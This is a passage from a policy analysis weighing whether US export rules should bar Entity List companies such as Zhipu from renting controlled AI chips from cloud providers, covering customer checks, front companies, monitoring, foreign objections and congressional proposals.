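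A ban on renting to listed companies would depend on providers identifying their customers, though identification alone would not stop anyone from renting. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed adapting banks' identity checks. The paper argued that these checks could warn the government of worrying developments in AI and let it design more targeted export controls. Without them, a provider might comply with a ban by never finding out who its customers were.

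### The same model from rented chips

The main argument for treating renting like buying is that Zhipu would get the same model from training on 1,000 rented H100s as on 1,000 of its own. In a May 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Tan called it "logically inconsistent" to restrict sales of chips while letting people use them remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as the easiest option for organisations that cannot buy the chips.

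The harms BIS wants to prevent also don't depend on who owns the hardware. In its November rule, BIS mentioned models that could help people develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. A developer could train any of these in somebody else's data centre. Yet a supplier needs a licence to send Zhipu one server with eight H100s, while a Malaysian data centre with no other Chinese customers can probably rent Zhipu 757 H100s without a licence.

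Renting chips is much like buying them, except that an owner can keep using its chips after the US government changes its policy. This similarity does not settle which rentals BIS should restrict. Zhipu's listing covers even ordinary office computers, so if the rules for renting should always match the rules for buying, Zhipu should not be able to rent an ordinary web server either. The case for restricting only rentals of controlled chips therefore has to rest on how much harm a customer could do with them.

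By that standard, some rentals may be too small to worry about. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing leading model but far too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, they totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the November threshold. A ban on listed companies would also cover rentals well below that threshold. The best reason to cover such small rentals is that running a finished model for a particular military purpose can take much less computing than training it did.

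### What a listing says about a company

A ban tied to the Entity List would restrict companies about which the End-User Review Committee has made a specific finding of harm or risk, whereas the headquarters test treats a Chinese drug company the same as a Chinese arms maker.

The finding behind a listing may be thin. BIS published only one sentence about Zhipu and its affiliates, for example. A more serious problem is that BIS has not found unlisted companies to be harmless. CSET wrote in 2023 that it was nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese organisation was purely commercial, partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. If that is right, a ban that covers only listed companies would miss many of the customers that most concern BIS.

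The list also includes companies added for reasons that have little to do with AI. BIS had restricted more than a thousand Chinese firms by September 2025, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). A trading company listed for shipping aircraft parts to Iran may have no use for an H100. BIS could add a numbered footnote to particular entries, as it did for Chinese chip designers in 2023, and apply the cloud ban only to those.

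Cloud companies can screen customers by name fairly easily. BIS's January 2026 policy on H200s already relies on Chinese importers to do this. If BIS expects a cloud company in Shanghai to turn Zhipu away, it can hardly argue that the same check is too difficult for one in Virginia. CSIS found that cloud providers tended to prefer licence rules based on the user's identity because these were relatively simple to implement.

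### Keeping office software out

A carelessly written ban would cover far more than AI chips. If BIS simply added remote access to an entry as broad as Zhipu's, an American company might need a licence to provide Zhipu's staff with email, payroll software or video calls. The change would also reverse BIS's 2014 position on hosted software.

Limiting the ban to controlled chips would remove most of this problem. Tan suggests a similar limit for cloud controls in general, because streaming, storage and other ordinary services do not need such powerful chips. But many office programs now include AI features, so if an accountant at Zhipu asks an online spreadsheet to summarise a table, a controlled chip may well produce the answer.

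BIS could avoid this by restricting only services that let customers train or run their own models. But it should not define those services by an industry label, as the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act does by covering only "infrastructure as a service." *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that this would cover a company that trains a model on rented bare machines but not one that uses a managed platform, where the provider sets up and runs the machines. Zhipu could get the same model either way, so the institute recommends a broader definition.

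### Front companies and resellers

CSIS warned that extending the Entity List to cloud services would become "a game of catch up", because companies would keep changing their names to escape it. A listed company can also sell part of its business, which may then stay off the list. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in 2020 to a group of buyers that included the Chinese government, and Liu reported that BIS had never listed Honor. Even the Affiliates Rule would not cover a business that its listed owner had sold, but a headquarters test would cover Honor because it is still a Chinese company.

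Resellers cause a similar problem. A customer can buy through a local intermediary, as Shenzhen University did. Tan adds that customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies, disguise their location or split a training job among several data centres.

These methods can defeat the headquarters test too. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that computing already reaches Chinese firms through apparently innocent intermediaries. But a ban on names would be easier to evade, because Zhipu would need only a Chinese intermediary that BIS had not listed. Under the headquarters test, it would need one outside China that could pass an ownership check despite its connection to Zhipu.

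Name checks still have some value. A new company with no products and an order for 5,000 chips should make any provider suspicious, and a small rental through a front company matters less. The November rule also requires data centres abroad to collect information about their customers' owners, so checking those owners against the Entity List would add little work. Getting customers to disclose who their own customers are would be harder.

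Providers would have to do most of this checking. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that enforcing hardware controls already strained BIS's resources.

### Watching customers instead of refusing them

Once Zhipu owns a chip, the US government has little control over how the company uses it, whereas a cloud provider can monitor or end a rental. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so allowing Chinese developers to rent from these providers might help intelligence agencies follow the developers' progress.

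Cloud access can be easier to withdraw than hardware. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. But withdrawing access does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

The intelligence argument is weaker in practice than it sounds. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that the government lacked visibility into commercial cloud computing because providers were not required to verify their customers or report on them. Tan also thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the US because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside it. If so, monitoring is a reason to allow some rentals in the US but not a good reason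 to allow them in other countries.

A licence requirement could allow monitoring to continue, since BIS could approve a rental on condition that the provider keeps and reports records of the customer's use. An outright prohibition would remove that option. Tan calls the value of the intelligence from monitoring an open question and advises Congress to evaluate it before restricting access.

### Where the customers might go

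Critics of export controls argue that they lead foreign customers to do without American technology. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that restrictions have pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips and helped China build its own software and networking equipment. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include corporations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, similarly objected that the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on computing power would push customers to foreign suppliers even if their technology was inferior, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

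For now, Chinese chipmakers cannot supply nearly enough chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. Some Chinese companies combine older Nvidia chips with domestic ones, but Triolo told Pak that this does not work for companies competing at the cutting edge. The Institute for Progress still expected American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing in 2027.

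The argument is also weaker against a ban on listed companies than against the November rule. Listed companies with broad entries already cannot buy American chips without a licence, so they have strong reasons to prepare to do without them. A cloud ban would increase their incentive to use Chinese processors, but probably not by much. A new restriction is more likely to change the plans of Chinese companies that BIS has not listed.

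If the ban covered only American cloud companies, listed companies might switch to foreign providers. Zhipu, for example, could rent the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian competitor. This would reduce the American company's revenue with almost no effect on Zhipu. BIS would therefore have to cover foreign providers too, through rules on their hardware, as it did in November.

Those providers could respond by buying Chinese chips. Tan thinks this is a real long-term risk in Southeast Asia, where countries that abandoned American hardware might abandon American technical standards too. In the short term, however, few Chinese AI chips are available for export.

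### Objections from other governments

A Malaysian data centre operator might reasonably ask why it needs Washington's permission to do business with a customer it can legally serve in Malaysia. CSET noted in 2023 that other governments might disagree about which Chinese organisations were helping the military. China's foreign ministry objected more broadly, calling the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

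Southeast Asia has money at stake. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from the November rule, having gained the most from the data centre boom. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders would wait if a developer could not tell them when its chips would arrive.

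A ban limited to listed companies would burden these countries much less, since their data centres could still serve Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. It would also be easier to justify if BIS explained what each company had done. So far, Singapore has been cautious rather than defiant about the broader rule. Its ministries said they were discussing it with American officials and exploring ways to give local companies "trusted access", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

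But a ban on named companies could cause more trouble with US allies, because the Entity List includes Japanese and South Korean companies. A data centre in Osaka might need a licence from BIS to rent chips to a Japanese company nearby. BIS could reply that suppliers already need a licence to sell that company American hardware. It would still be easier to leave allied companies out of the cloud ban unless BIS had a particular reason to include them.

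Data centres could also face conflicting laws. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry warned that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Okun and Viterale in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. A provider that refused to serve Zhipu and cited the Entity List as its reason might be especially exposed to that accusation.

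A narrower ban would not necessarily provoke less retaliation either. The Affiliates Rule dealt only with companies connected to listed parties, yet China's Commerce Ministry called it "extremely malicious" and China soon restricted exports of rare earths. Tan notes that American tariffs were another cause, and that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. China has so far responded more mildly to the much broader remote access rule, threatening countermeasures but not reimposing its rare earth controls before the November summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thought reimposing them would destroy the trade truce.

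### Advice from before the November rule

In the first of two 2023 posts on cloud controls, CSET advised against restricting cloud access for all users in China, because it thought this was infeasible and might backfire. In its view, BIS could restrict cloud services only by regulating US persons. Foreign providers could then avoid the rule by removing Americans from their China sales teams, leaving American companies with most of the burden. Allied governments could not easily adopt similar controls because they had no similar power over their own citizens.

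CSET also noted that providers did not have to find out who their customers were. BIS could punish a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had known about a prohibited rental. Chinese companies might get similar performance by combining many chips too weak for the controls to cover.

In the second post, CSET was more open to controls on "specific problematic actors". It discussed customers connected with China's military, security or intelligence services, not everybody on the Entity List, and considered restricting all cloud services to them, including those that used ordinary chips. This approach would have covered fewer customers than a ban on listed parties, but more services. CSET said only that a targeted policy might be feasible, and left detailed recommendations for later work.

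Some of CSET's reasons no longer apply. The November rule regulates foreign data centres through their American chips, so a French provider cannot escape it by having no American staff. Suppliers must also ask those data centres how they check their customers. But American data centres still have no such duty, and governments continue to disagree about which companies are dangerous.

CSET had also thought that China's data rules would encourage companies to train their models at home, but it warned that they might go abroad if the hardware gap grew, and many evidently did. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress estimated that about three-quarters of China's overseas computing was in Southeast Asia and, before the new rule, expected rentals abroad to reach 31 percent of all China's computing by the end of 2027.

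Tan neither fully supported nor fully opposed cloud controls, but expected the US to need some restriction eventually. One argument for waiting was that the government could cut off Chinese access only once, so it should save that threat until China's AI became more dangerous. The November rule has already used up much of that threat for foreign data centres, but not for American ones.

Tan proposed starting with strict customer checks on known Entity List companies and their affiliates, with audits when a renter passed a computing threshold. The first part is difficult because a provider has to identify all its customers to find out which are listed. The threshold would help by directing the closest checks to the largest rentals.

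Tan also recommended restricting American and foreign data centres together, so that customers would not move from one to the other. BIS has so far restricted only the foreign ones, and ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will now start renting in Virginia on a large scale. That possibility is the best practical argument for also banning cloud rentals to companies on the Entity List. The ban would at least stop those companies from moving to American data centres while Congress decides what to do about other Chinese customers.

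### What industry and Congress have asked for

The chip industry has generally opposed restrictions that the US imposes alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) listed avoiding such controls as its first recommendation in its comments on the Affiliates Rule. Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of cloud controls reply that this access helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that have spent billions on their own models.

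Before the November rule came out, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That would keep a data centre below BIS's 50 percent test but could leave it far above the new threshold. If the limit applied to computing power, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them, or 78 million TPP, to Chinese companies. Nvidia's limit also treated Zhipu the same as a Chinese company that BIS had never listed.

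Members of both parties in Congress support closing the gap. The sponsors of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act include the Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. But the bill would give BIS a general power over remote access, and the defence bill provisions focus on countries rather than named companies. Some members have for years doubted the value of relying on names. A 2023 House Foreign Affairs Committee report called the government's use of the Entity List "ineffective" and recommended extending the list to listed companies' subsidiaries.

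Customer identification has support from both parties too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both proposed it. For American data centres, it would have to come before or alongside a ban on serving listed companies, because a provider in Virginia cannot refuse Zhipu if it does not know that Zhipu is the customer.
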